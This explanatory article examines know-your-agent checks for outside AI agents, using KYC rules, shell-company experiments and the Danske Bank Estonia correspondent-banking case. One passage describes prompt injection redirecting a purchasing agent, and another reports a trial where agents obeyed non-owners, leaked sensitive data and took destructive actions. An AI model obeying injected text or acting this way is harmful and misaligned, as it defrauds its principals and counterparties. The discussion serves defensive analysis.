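# Know-your-agent regimes: how firms vet AI agents sent by other organisations

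## What a firm must decide when someone else's AI agent asks to transact

A know-your-agent (KYA) regime is a set of rules and checks that a firm uses to identify an outside AI agent, the party behind it and the limits of its authority, before and while dealing with it. The name is modelled on "know your customer", the duty of banks to identify the people and companies whose money they handle. Interest has grown since 2025, as companies began to let software choose goods, place orders and start payments, tasks that employees used to do.

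An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through several steps and can act on other systems. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes systems that do this with little human input. The newest agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a product catalogue, an email account or a payment service. These tools make an agent risky to deal with, because an agent that misreads a price may buy ten thousand units of a product, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

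A manufacturer running low on machine bearings might use a purchasing agent that a software vendor runs on its behalf. The purchasing agent compares suppliers, picks one, and hands the payment to a second agent, which belongs to a payments company. The second agent places the order with the supplier and pays. *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, opens with a similar buyer.

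The manufacturer is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The software vendor and the payments company are *operators*, because each runs one of the agents. A manufacturer that ran its own purchasing agent would be both principal and operator. The supplier is a *relying party*, because it receives the request and must decide whether to trust it. The payments company is also a relying party, because it acts on what the purchasing agent sends, so it has already taken some of the information on trust by the time an order reaches the supplier. The *delegation chain* is the sequence of grants of authority from the manufacturer through the purchasing agent to the payment agent.

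### Why an outside agent is neither the firm's own software nor a human buyer

The supplier probably has agents of its own, which it can manage directly because it chose the model, decided which systems they may access, keeps the logs and can switch them off. It can do none of this with the manufacturer's agent. Relying parties depend on the "judgment, competence, and self-description" of whoever deploys the agent, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose lead author once ran the main US regulator of national banks. Hsu and colleagues add that the deploying teams do not always know how far their agents can reach.

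Firms have dealt with human buyers from outside for centuries. Another organisation's AI agent is also an outsider, but it lacks most of what a human buyer has: one body, a name, an employer and an identity that tends to stay the same from day to day.

Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run many copies at once. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, conclude that nobody can enforce an agent's uniqueness without tying it to particular hardware. Ten orders from "the manufacturer's purchasing agent" could come from one agent, from ten authorised copies, or from one authorised agent and nine that the manufacturer doesn't know about. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes how a fraudster could use swarms of cloned agents to manipulate markets and evade reputation systems while denying responsibility.

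An agent can also change from one order to the next, though the supplier would see the same name on both. According to Hsu and colleagues, an agent's risk shifts whenever the operator updates the model, adds tools or alters its access rights, and a deployment can lose its limits without anyone at the institution deciding to remove them. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, calls a version of this "definition drift", in which someone swaps the model or weakens the agent's instructions after approval and nobody repeats the review.

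Even an unchanged agent may respond differently to the same request. A language model draws each fragment of text from a probability distribution, so identical prompts can produce different outputs, as Davidovic and Tourpe explain. Operators can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which in finance they typically keep very low. This makes the agent more predictable, but it still does not follow fixed rules, and nobody can guarantee that it would repeat a particular decision. A supplier that tests an agent with a hundred orders therefore sees only a sample of its behaviour. Payment systems, by contrast, apply fixed rules and must give the same result every time, and much of the IMF note concerns how to connect agents to them.

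Finally, an agent has no assets and no legal personality. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes agents that operate independently of any human sponsor, concedes that they would begin without credit and suggests that they pledge their reputation as collateral. Reputation is weak collateral. According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an agent that cheats gains immediately but loses the future value of its old reputation and must spend resources building a new identity. If a new identity takes few resources to build, the loss need not last, and reputation alone may not deter cheating. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, likewise argue that agents built on language models lack the grounding that reputation mechanisms need.

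A human buyer might also be unable to pay for a mistaken order, but a human buyer has an employer, and courts have long experience in deciding when an employer must honour what its employee agreed to. With an AI agent, the supplier first has to find the person or company the agent acts for.

### Five questions for the supplier

Before it ships the bearings, the supplier needs to know:

1. Who runs the agent?
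2. For whom does it act?
3. What may it do?
4. Does it still behave as expected?
5. Who can stop it, and who makes good a loss?

Proof of identity can establish who runs the agent and for whom it acts. But even if the payments company proves that the payment agent is its own, and a signed credential shows that the manufacturer is at the start of the chain, the supplier still cannot tell whether the manufacturer would want this order.

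Suppose the manufacturer has allowed its agent to spend up to $20,000 a month on bearings, and the agent places an order for $60,000. The order is unauthorised even though every identity in the chain is genuine. To catch this, the supplier needs the *mandate*, which is a record, usually digitally signed, of what the principal has authorised the agent to do. Davidovic and Tourpe regard authorisation as one of the areas where agents fit existing law badly. Most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an authorised instruction from the account holder or its legally recognised agent. But when software decides when and how much to pay, someone may have given only a general permission weeks earlier, with no instruction for the individual payment.

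The proposed remedy splits the process into three layers. In the first, the agent interprets what its principal wants and proposes a transaction. In the second, fixed rules check the proposal against the mandate, the spending limits and the legal requirements, and return it if it fails. The third moves the money irrevocably, without relying on an agent's judgement. This is a sensible design for a payment system, but the supplier in the example is outside the second layer and has to trust someone else's assurance that the checks were done.

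Authority is harder to check when it is passed along a chain. Otsuka and colleagues state that each hand-over should narrow the set of permitted actions and never widen it. OAuth 2.0, a common web standard for letting one application act on a user's behalf, handles a single hand-over well, but they found no deployed standard for several in a row. The bearings order involves two, from the manufacturer to the purchasing agent and from there to the payment agent, so it is already beyond what OAuth can verify. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, extends the concern to the model providers, data services and wallet operators on which each agent depends. His test is whether every economically important step stayed within the mandate, which authorising the account at the outset does not establish.

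A valid mandate does not show that the agent is still working properly, either. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, a product page the purchasing agent reads may contain text written to redirect it, such as an instruction to prefer a certain seller or ship to a new address. The redirected agent keeps its identity and permissions while acting for someone else. According to Otsuka and colleagues, verifying what an agent is with a credential cannot guarantee what it will do.

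There is some evidence that this happens outside thought experiments. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira reports on a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers interacted with live agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive actions. The trial was exploratory and yielded eleven case studies, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often. Quadri tested monitoring software he designed on 1,200 hostile probes and detected 89% of them, but he suspects that any filter outside the agent will inevitably miss some. He also cites attacks in which a compromised agent at the edge of a group steers the uncompromised agent that coordinates the group, with success rates of 40 to 78% against undefended systems. The supplier is in a worse position than Quadri's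 software, which runs alongside the agent, because the supplier sees only an order.

Hsu and colleagues propose that the deployer publish a testable claim about each agent, covering how much it does on its own, where it works, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. The claim would expire after a set period or a material change, such as a new model. At the lowest level of assurance, the deployer compiles the evidence itself, and at the next, the deployer tests the agent in its own environment. At the highest, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. Only the highest level lets a supplier avoid relying on the deployer's word, and it will presumably cost the most.

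A firm must also decide how to stop an agent that has gone wrong. If the manufacturer notices a mistake at noon and tells the software vendor to halt the purchasing agent, that won't stop an order that the payment agent, at another company, received a minute earlier. Davidovic and Tourpe argue for "kill switches" that work before a payment becomes final, because reversing it afterwards may be impossible. They point out that existing switches, such as those in algorithmic trading, rely on regulated intermediaries and central control, which agents working across several platforms may not have. Someone could also trigger a switch without authority and shut down legitimate business. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore prefer graduated responses, with control spread over several points.

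If nobody stops the order in time, someone has to bear the cost. The manufacturer will say that the agent exceeded its mandate. The software vendor may blame a model update it did not write, and the payments company can fairly say that it passed on what it received. In Davidovic and Tourpe's reading, liability depends on whether the agent acted within its authority and whether the harm came from its own conduct or from the principal's instructions, and the line between them is unclear. If an agent invents an account number and sends money there, it is hard to tell under existing rules whether that was unauthorised use or the user's negligence. Biometric Update's *A world of powerful AI agents needs new identity framework* notes that accepting terms is usually assumed to be a conscious human decision, so an agent's automatic consent may not bind its user to the contract.

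### The phrase, and whether any law requires the check

Quadri credits the phrase "Know Your Agent" to a 2025 paper by Tomer Jordi Chaffer, a law student at McGill University, on governing the identity of AI agents online. In a short policy proposal, Chaffer explains that he modelled the idea on know your customer. Every agent would get a verifiable digital identity, someone would track its behaviour, and its code would contain the rules. RNWY's *Know Your Agent*, an undated page from a vendor, instead traces the term to early 2025 research at MIT and to the identity-checking companies Sumsub and Trulioo. Because know your customer is so familiar, several people may well have coined the phrase independently.

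Vendors soon turned know-your-agent checks into products. Vouched, a company that began by verifying people, proposed a know-your-agent framework in 2025 and later took its open version to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), a standards body. DIF says a service must ask which agent has arrived, who sent it and whether that person authorised the action. Finance uses nearly the same list. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026), in *Fortune*, quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, at a forum in September: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" Ant's payments arm is working with Mastercard and Visa on ways to recognise one another's trusted agents.

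These lists cover identity and authority but leave out how an agent behaves, how it can be stopped and who covers losses. That is understandable, since an identity check is a much more attractive product to sell than a promise to pay for someone else's faulty agent. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) raises broader concerns about the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

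Regulators have so far mostly held off on setting rules. Davidovic and Tourpe, two IMF staff members, suggest that regulators consider know-your-agent requirements that would link a verifiable identity for each financial bot to a legal entity, but their suggestion is not binding. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the European Union, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore and found no liability framework for autonomous agents in any of them. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. The United States had no federal law on AI identity.

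American bank regulators have issued two relevant documents in 2026, but neither covers the vetting of outside agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued jointly with two other agencies in April, excludes generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued in November, is a framework for examiners that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It deals with the AI that banks themselves use, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. A supplier that vets an outside agent in December 2026 is therefore most likely doing so by choice or under a contract. Older duties still apply, however. Gong points out that software cannot become a counterparty in conventional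 finance on its own, because someone must open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks and accept liability.

### What finance has already tried

The older *know your customer* (KYC) rules oblige banks and some other firms to identify their customers and understand the risk they pose. For a company, this generally means looking for the *beneficial owner*, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. Like an AI agent, a company can be genuine on paper without revealing who is behind it.

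In *correspondent banking*, one bank makes payments for another, usually because the second lacks access to a currency or country. The correspondent bank knows the other bank, called the respondent, but typically has no direct relationship with the respondent's customers and relies on the respondent to vet them. This is the closest older parallel to the delegation chain, and the supplier is in much the same position as the correspondent.

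A supplier that blocks every AI agent makes the same choice as a bank that *de-risks*, which means ending or refusing relations with a whole class of customers instead of managing the risk of each. This can be cheaper when checking customers costs more than their business earns, but honest customers lose access along with the rest.

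## Customer identification and the shell-company experiments

A bank that does not want to refuse a whole class of customers has to examine them one at a time. Banks call this customer due diligence, and they do it in much the same way around the world because nearly every country has adopted the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Recommendation 10 of those standards (FATF 2012, since amended) sets out the core of the procedure.

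### The checks, in order

Suppose the software vendor from the bearings example wants a business account. The bank first *identifies* the vendor by collecting enough facts to tell it apart from every other company. Under the US customer identification rules, these are a name, an address and a taxpayer number, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. The bank then *verifies* the facts against something other than the customer's word, such as a certificate of incorporation.

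By now the bank knows that the vendor exists, but not who is behind it. US rules in force since 2018 require the bank to ask a new corporate customer to name everyone who owns at least 25% of it, directly or through other companies, and one person who runs it. The bank checks each person's identity, usually against a passport or driving licence, but it may normally take the company's word that these are the right people. If the vendor names Maria Lopez as its owner, the bank checks that she is Maria Lopez but normally doesn't have to check that she owns the company.

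The bank also asks what the account is for. The vendor might say it expects monthly fees from forty manufacturers, mostly in Ohio. The bank later uses this answer for *monitoring*, which consists largely of comparing the account's payments with what the customer said to expect. A $2 million payment from a trading firm in Cyprus would not match that answer, and if the vendor can't explain it, the bank should report it to the authorities.

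Before opening the account, the bank checks the company and the people it has named against sanctions lists. This duty comes from sanctions law and other FATF recommendations, and it applies however small the account. The software that compares names must allow for different spellings, so staff spend much of their time clearing customers who merely share a name with someone on a list.

Banks are supposed to check customers more closely when the risk is higher, a principle that FATF calls the risk-based approach. A local bakery should get a light check, and a company from a country known for corruption should get a thorough one. FATF's latest amendments to its notes to Recommendation 10 (FATF, 2025) were meant to promote financial inclusion, since heavy checks can keep low-risk people out of banks.

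### How a controller can stay below 25%

Suppose Ana owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of the software vendor. Six unconnected investors own 10% of the vendor each. US banks would calculate Ana's indirect stake as 0.60 × 0.40 = 24%, which is below the 25% at which the vendor must name her as an owner. Nobody else reaches that threshold. Yet Ana decides how the holding company votes, and she needs only two of the six investors to vote with her to win any ordinary vote. The bank still gets the name of one person who runs the vendor, but this can be a chief executive whom Ana chose.

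British company law would catch Ana, because it treats the majority owner of a holding company as holding everything the company holds, so she would count as holding 40%. FATF's notes give 25% only as an example, and they direct banks to look for other means of control when shareholdings don't show who is in charge. Ana could get around this too, by having her brother hold shares for her or by lending the vendor money on terms that let her replace its directors.

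The threshold also weakens sanctions screening. In the United States, a company is off limits if sanctioned people together own 50% or more of it, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. Three sanctioned shareholders with 24% each would together own 72%, but the ownership rule would not require the company to name any of them.

### Relying on someone else's check

FATF's Recommendation 17 lets countries allow a bank to rely on a third party to identify the customer and the beneficial owner and to establish the purpose of the account, but not to monitor it. The bank must obtain the information immediately and make sure it can get copies of the documents on request. It must also check that the third party is supervised and follows the same standards, and it should consider the risks of the country where the third party is based. The bank remains responsible for any failures in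 the third party's checks.

The US identification rules are somewhat more lenient. A bank may rely on another federally regulated institution to check customers if that institution agrees by contract to certify every year that it does the checks. If this reliance was reasonable, regulators don't hold the bank responsible for the other institution's failure.

The supplier of the bearings would no doubt like to rely on the payments company in the same way, but it gets at best an *attestation*, a statement that a check took place or a fact is true, made by one party and relied on by another. The payments company may well be supervised, but without a contract the supplier has no right to see the documents, and nobody has promised it that the check covered the software vendor's owners.

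### Emails from 21 invented consultants

Researchers can test whether firms make these checks by posing as customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman did this on a large scale in *Global Shell Games*, reporting their results in 2012 and expanding them into a book in 2014. They asked corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients, for a *shell company*, one with no real business of its own. A shell company can still hold a bank account and own property, and it typically costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Most serve legal purposes, but one whose owner nobody can trace is ideal for laundering money, so international rules require that the authorities be able to find the owner. Findley and colleagues argue that, in practice, only the provider is in a position to collect the owner's name.

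The three researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Of these, 1,785 providers were in the United States, 444 in other members of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries), 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries. Every consultant wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his business confidential. Most of the emails asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed.

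The researchers varied the rest of the email and assigned the versions at random, so any differences in the answers beyond chance must come from the emails. The baseline consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. A "corruption" consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement, and a "terrorism" consultant might be a Lebanese national in Saudi Arabia who advised Muslim charities. Other versions cited the international rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

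A provider met the standard if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo identity document. Of the replies, 48% offered a company without meeting this standard. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller breakdown of the same round, although it puts the number of emails at 7,146. About 61% of the emails got no answer. Of the providers that did answer, roughly 27% refused the business, 25% asked for certified identification, 26% asked for something weaker and 22% asked for no identification. In reply to an earlier enquiry, one provider had explained its approach to confidentiality by saying that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

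Providers in tax havens were less likely than those in rich countries to offer a company without identification. To get one such offer, a customer would have had to email an average of 25 providers in tax havens, 12 in developing countries, and about 8 in developed countries outside the main US sample. Of 2,996 emails to American providers, 2,336 got no reply, 324 got a refusal, 62 got a request for some kind of identification, and 274 got an offer that required none. Only ten of the 1,722 providers in the US sample asked for certified documents. *Anonymous shell companies*, a peer-reviewed article by Allred, Findley and colleagues on 1,639 of these providers, also found that those in OECD countries complied least.

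The supposed customer's risk made less difference than it should have. The table gives the results as shares of all emails sent.

| Email | Number sent | No identification | Some | Certified | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International sample** | | | | | | |
| Baseline | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
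| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Extra payment offered | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| **US sample** | | | | | | |
| Baseline | 829 | 11.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
| Corruption risk | 533 | 10.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 78.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 557 | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
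| Tax authority mentioned | 553 | 7.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 79.9% |

The customer from Uzbekistan could get an untraceable company about as easily as the customer from Norway. The corruption email reduced requests for certified documents from 18.9% to 15.2%, which Findley and colleagues found particularly worrying, but this drop comes mostly from providers that didn't answer. Among providers that replied, 34% asked for certified documents in response to the baseline email, 33% in response to the corruption email and 37% in response to the terrorism email. Providers that were suspicious of a customer tended to ignore him, and those that replied mostly sent their standard list of requirements.

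It is hard to say how much of the silence was screening. Findley and colleagues later sent the silent providers a harmless message asking whether they were still in business, and more than 90% ignored that too, so most of them probably don't answer strangers at all. But the terrorism email raised the non-response rate in the international sample by 13 percentage points. Since the assignment was random, some providers must have read the email and decided not to reply.

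Fewer providers asked for certified documents when offered extra money, but the share willing to ask for nothing also fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. The report's conclusion that a significant proportion of providers "can be bribed" therefore goes further than these results support.

### Real companies and 5,000 banks

A shell company is of limited use without a bank account, and banks face far heavier penalties than the firms that form companies. For their next experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, set up real companies and emailed about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries. They planned twelve companies, in places ranging from New Zealand to the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan, but the Pakistani company was still unregistered two years later. This time the emails contained nothing false, but they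 did not mention the study. Some versions cited the rules on identification, and one said the owner would not reveal his identity.

The banks received 15,563 emails and answered 3,532, or 22.7%. Neither the company's origin nor its stated turnover, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made much difference to whether a bank offered an account or which documents it wanted. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars had expected much larger effects.

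Banks refused or ignored customers more often when they had a link to Pakistan or demanded secrecy, but did not examine them more closely. In the secrecy case this seems to be the right response, because a bank is not supposed to open an account for a company if it can't learn who owns it. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an account by a network of investigative journalists, reports a more troubling result. About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's, so a research assistant who only represented the company could have sent her own passport.

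Summarising the published version in *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest that large organisations fall into routines. Banks write manuals and checklists to stop employees deciding on a whim, but an employee who follows a checklist can't easily assess each customer individually. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested it only indirectly. An email is also an early stage of opening an account, so a bank that sends every enquirer the same list of documents might still examine the application more closely when it arrives.

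### Whether the checks stop crime

These experiments test whether firms say they will check a customer's identity, and whether the customer's apparent risk changes their answer. They don't measure how much crime the checks prevent. Nobody knows how many criminals decided against a shell company because they would have had to send a passport, or how many sent someone else's, as North Korean remote workers have done to get hired. A certified copy in a provider's files is also useful only once an investigator asks for it.

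The best evidence for identification rules comes from the places that enforce them. In eight jurisdictions that each received at least 25 of the researchers' emails, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no provider offered a company without identification. Several of the countries that regulate providers had near-perfect records. Findley, Gullo and colleagues also compared the results of the first experiment with a score for how strict each jurisdiction's laws were in 2010, and found that providers under stricter laws complied more. They call the relationship relatively strong, but the score explains only 17% of the variation. There is also experimental evidence. Offers of a company without identification from American providers fell from 11.1% to 7.6% when the email mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, enforced disclosure. In emails to providers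 abroad, mentioning FATF penalties had no significant effect, presumably because FATF does not conduct audits itself.

Enforcement can make firms collect names, which give the police somewhere to start. This is particularly useful when the trail would otherwise end at a shell company. But a criminal who is asked for identification can try another provider. In the international sample, 8.4% of emails produced an offer without identification. If providers decide independently of one another, a customer who sends 30 emails has a 93% chance of at least one such offer. Halving the rate would mean sending about 61 emails for the same chance, which is perhaps an extra afternoon's work. Honest customers, meanwhile, bear the burden of the checks every time.

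The results over time also favour the sceptics. When the researchers repeated the shell-company experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws, offers without identification had risen from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and requests for certified documents had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two lists of providers differed, so this is weak evidence of a decline, but the results don't suggest any improvement. Findley, Gullo and colleagues quote David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, who spoke in 2019 of "a 100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks. They also point out that the public ownership registers several governments have introduced don't verify what companies enter; the British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

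This evidence suggests that a check is worth much less than its cost implies if every firm performs it the same way and a customer can avoid it by trying another firm. It does not prove that the costs exceed the benefits, because no one has a good measure of the crime prevented.

### Ownership reporting in the United States

In 2021 Congress tried to reduce the dependence on providers and banks by passing the Corporate Transparency Act. It required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which would keep the names in a database for investigators. In March 2025 an interim FinCEN rule exempted domestic companies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what US persons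 had already reported. Treasury described the requirement as a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones.

The rule took effect on 14 August, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. On 27 October the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued. They want a federal court in Oregon to strike down both the 2025 and 2026 rules, and they also object to FinCEN's deletion of the data, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says that the rule exempts 99.9% of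 businesses and that FinCEN is expected to finish deleting the data by February 2027. Earlier in October the Supreme Court had declined to hear two cases about the Act brought by small-business groups, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026).

The exemption concerns reports to the government. Treasury's list of changes does not mention banks' separate duty to ask corporate customers who owns them. But a bank can't check a Delaware company's answer against a current federal record.

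### An agent whose operator is a shell

Suppose the supplier receives an order from a purchasing agent whose registered operator is Kestrel Automation LLC, a Wyoming company. The agent's credential is genuine and Kestrel exists, which would satisfy Davidovic and Tourpe's suggestion of linking each financial bot to a legal entity. The supplier still doesn't know who controls the agent. The firm that formed Kestrel may not know either, since Wyoming providers were among the most willing in the first experiment to form companies without identification.

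In finance, the person behind Kestrel would be called an unidentified beneficial owner. To the supplier, this person is an *obscured principal*, a party who controls or benefits from a transaction but does not appear in what the relying party checks. They could be a competitor, someone under sanctions or a fraudster the supplier blocked last month. Blocking Kestrel would not help for long, because the same agent could return under another cheap company. If the order goes wrong, the supplier can sue Kestrel, but Kestrel may have no assets.

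Kestrel's bank account is mildly reassuring, because a bank should have asked who owns the company. But the supplier can't see the answer, and the bank may have accepted just the passport of whoever filled in the form. To do better, the supplier would have to ask for the owner's identity and for evidence tying that person to the company, such as a shareholder register and the agreements that decide who can replace the directors. Few suppliers will do this for a box of bearings. For a small order, it makes more sense to demand payment in advance, or a guarantee from a company with assets, without establishing who owns Kestrel. Payment in advance protects the supplier if Kestrel has no assets, but not if the money was stolen and its owner wants it back.

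## Correspondent banking: Danske Bank Estonia and Habib Bank New York

Money from Kestrel Automation, the shell company that ordered the bearings, might pass through several banks on its way to the supplier, and only the first would have Kestrel as its customer. Suppose Kestrel banks in Tallinn, Estonia, and pays the supplier $60,000 in advance.

The Tallinn bank deducts $60,000 from Kestrel's balance and sends an instruction to its correspondent, the New York bank where it keeps a dollar account. The instruction usually travels over SWIFT, a messaging network for banks. The New York bank checks the names in the message against the sanctions lists, deducts $60,000 from the Tallinn bank's account and sends the money to the supplier's bank.

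| Bank | Its customer | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn bank (respondent) | Kestrel | Kestrel's application, the passport of its supposed owner, all payments through its account |
| New York bank (correspondent) | The Tallinn bank | The names and account numbers in the message, the amount, perhaps a few words on its purpose |
| Supplier's bank | The supplier | The message it receives, and the supplier's own account |

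Unlike the Tallinn bank, the New York bank handles dollar payments for many banks, so it may notice money moving in a circle between companies that bank in different places. But it doesn't know who owns Kestrel.

The New York bank would know even less if Kestrel banked with a small savings bank that used the Tallinn bank's dollar account. This is a *nested relationship*, in which a third institution uses an account that the correspondent opened for its respondent. The New York bank's customer is still the Tallinn bank, and the New York bank learns of the savings bank only if the Tallinn bank mentions it. If the message also leaves out Kestrel, the New York bank sees only the Tallinn bank paying an American company.

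### What a correspondent has to check

FATF's Recommendation 13 adds to the ordinary customer checks when a correspondent and its respondent are in different countries. The correspondent must understand the respondent's business and find out about its reputation, the quality of its supervision and any past investigations. It must also assess the respondent's controls against money laundering, and a senior manager must approve the relationship. If the respondent lets its customers use the correspondent's account directly, for example by writing cheques on it, the correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has checked those customers and can hand over the results, according to *FATF Recommendation 13*, a page from FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF.

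Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 requires due diligence on foreign correspondent accounts. The checks are stricter for foreign banks with offshore licences and for those licensed in certain countries of concern. For these banks, the correspondent must also ask whether other foreign banks use the account, and must identify the respondent's main owners if its shares are not publicly traded. The Estonian branch of a Danish bank would not have fallen into either category.

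Section 313 bans accounts for *shell banks*, which have no physical presence anywhere and do not belong to a supervised banking group. A correspondent must also take reasonable steps to stop a respondent from passing its access to a shell bank. Under the Treasury's rules, the correspondent can satisfy this duty by having the respondent sign a certificate every three years.

Much of the rest of the process also depends on the respondent's own statements. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, first released a standard questionnaire for respondents in 2017. The *Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) V1.4* (2023), which banks were still completing in September 2026, covers ownership, customers, sanctions screening, fraud and other topics, often through yes-or-no questions. Community Bank Bangladesh answered in its completed copy, *Wolfsberg Group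 Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) V1.4* (2025), that it did not allow nested relationships with foreign banks and that it had procedures for identifying such relationships.

The respondent's head of correspondent banking and its head of financial crime compliance must both sign the form. The Wolfsberg Group's *CBDDQ/FCCQ FAQs V3.0* recommends updating the form every 12 to 18 months and describes it as a baseline that is sufficient in most circumstances but not all.

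According to FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016), correspondents may get their information from the respondent but have to verify it, for instance against company registers, regulators' records and press reports. For riskier respondents, they might also read the independent audit, interview compliance staff or visit. The Wolfsberg Group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking* (2022) recommends comparing what a respondent said about its controls with how they work in practice.

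### Why the duty stops at the respondent

These rules generally don't require the New York bank to identify Kestrel's owner. FATF stresses this in its guidance because many banks believed they had to "know their customer's customer".

There are good reasons not to make correspondents check their respondents' customers too. According to FATF, a large international bank typically acts as a correspondent for thousands of other banks. If it had 1,000 respondents with 100,000 customers each, it would need files on 100 million people and companies, all of whom another bank would already have to check. Faced with that duty, a correspondent would probably drop most of its respondents. Banks were already closing accounts when FATF wrote the guidance, and FATF feared that payments would move to channels with little or no regulation.

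The correspondent has to monitor the respondent's payments, and when one looks odd it sends a request for information. It might ask how long the respondent has known the customer, who owns the company, where the money came from and what the payment was for. In practice it asks after the payment has gone through, so the answer can only help it decide about later payments.

This division of labour is reasonable if the respondent does its checks and answers honestly. Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, did neither in Estonia.

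### What Danske told its American banks

Danske acquired its Estonian business in 2007 when it bought Sampo Bank of Finland. The business earned more than half of its profits from customers outside Estonia, including many in Russia, and many of these customers wanted to make payments in dollars. Danske processed about $160 billion for them through American banks between 2007 and 2016. The details come from the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in December 2022. It covers Danske's dealings with three American correspondent banks, identified only by number.

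The warnings began in the year of the purchase. Russia's central bank wrote to Danske about transactions worth billions of roubles a month, in payment for goods that never crossed a border. Estonia's financial regulator found that the branch had mostly adequate written policies but followed them only "formally". In 2008 Danske cancelled a plan to move the branch onto the group's computer system because it would "simply be too expensive". The move would have let head office monitor the branch's customers directly.

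In September 2008, staff from U.S. Bank 1 visited Tallinn. The branch's employees falsely told them that the branch had no representative office in Moscow and that every customer had to attend a meeting in Estonia before opening an account. But they also admitted that the branch had no automated monitoring and that, when Bank 1 asked about a suspicious customer, they advised the customer to split its business among two or three companies so that Bank 1's software would not detect it.

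Bank 1 asked them to stop. In a call that November, executives from Danske's head office told Bank 1 that it had misunderstood. They said that customers divided their business to increase "transparency" and that Tallinn would have monitoring software by the end of 2009. Tallinn never got the software, and Bank 1 kept the account for almost five more years.

An exchange that began in December 2011 shows how little a request for information can achieve. Bank 1 asked about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with parties under US sanctions. The branch's relationship manager named the owner but answered "no" when Bank 1 asked whether there was anything more to know about the company or its affiliates, although the owner had three other accounts at the branch. In February 2012, Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending the company's payments, and the relationship manager replied, correctly,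 that the company no longer had an account. The company had closed the account itself, and its owner carried on through the other three, so Bank 1 was wrong to think it had got rid of the customer.

By 2013 Bank 1 had seen so many suspicious payments that it wanted to end its relationship with the branch. Danske had again falsely assured it that monitoring was automated and that the branch did not use outside agents. Bank 1 let Danske close the account voluntarily, to preserve its relationship with the rest of the group. The branch had moved $34 billion through the account for non-resident customers between 2011 and 2013.

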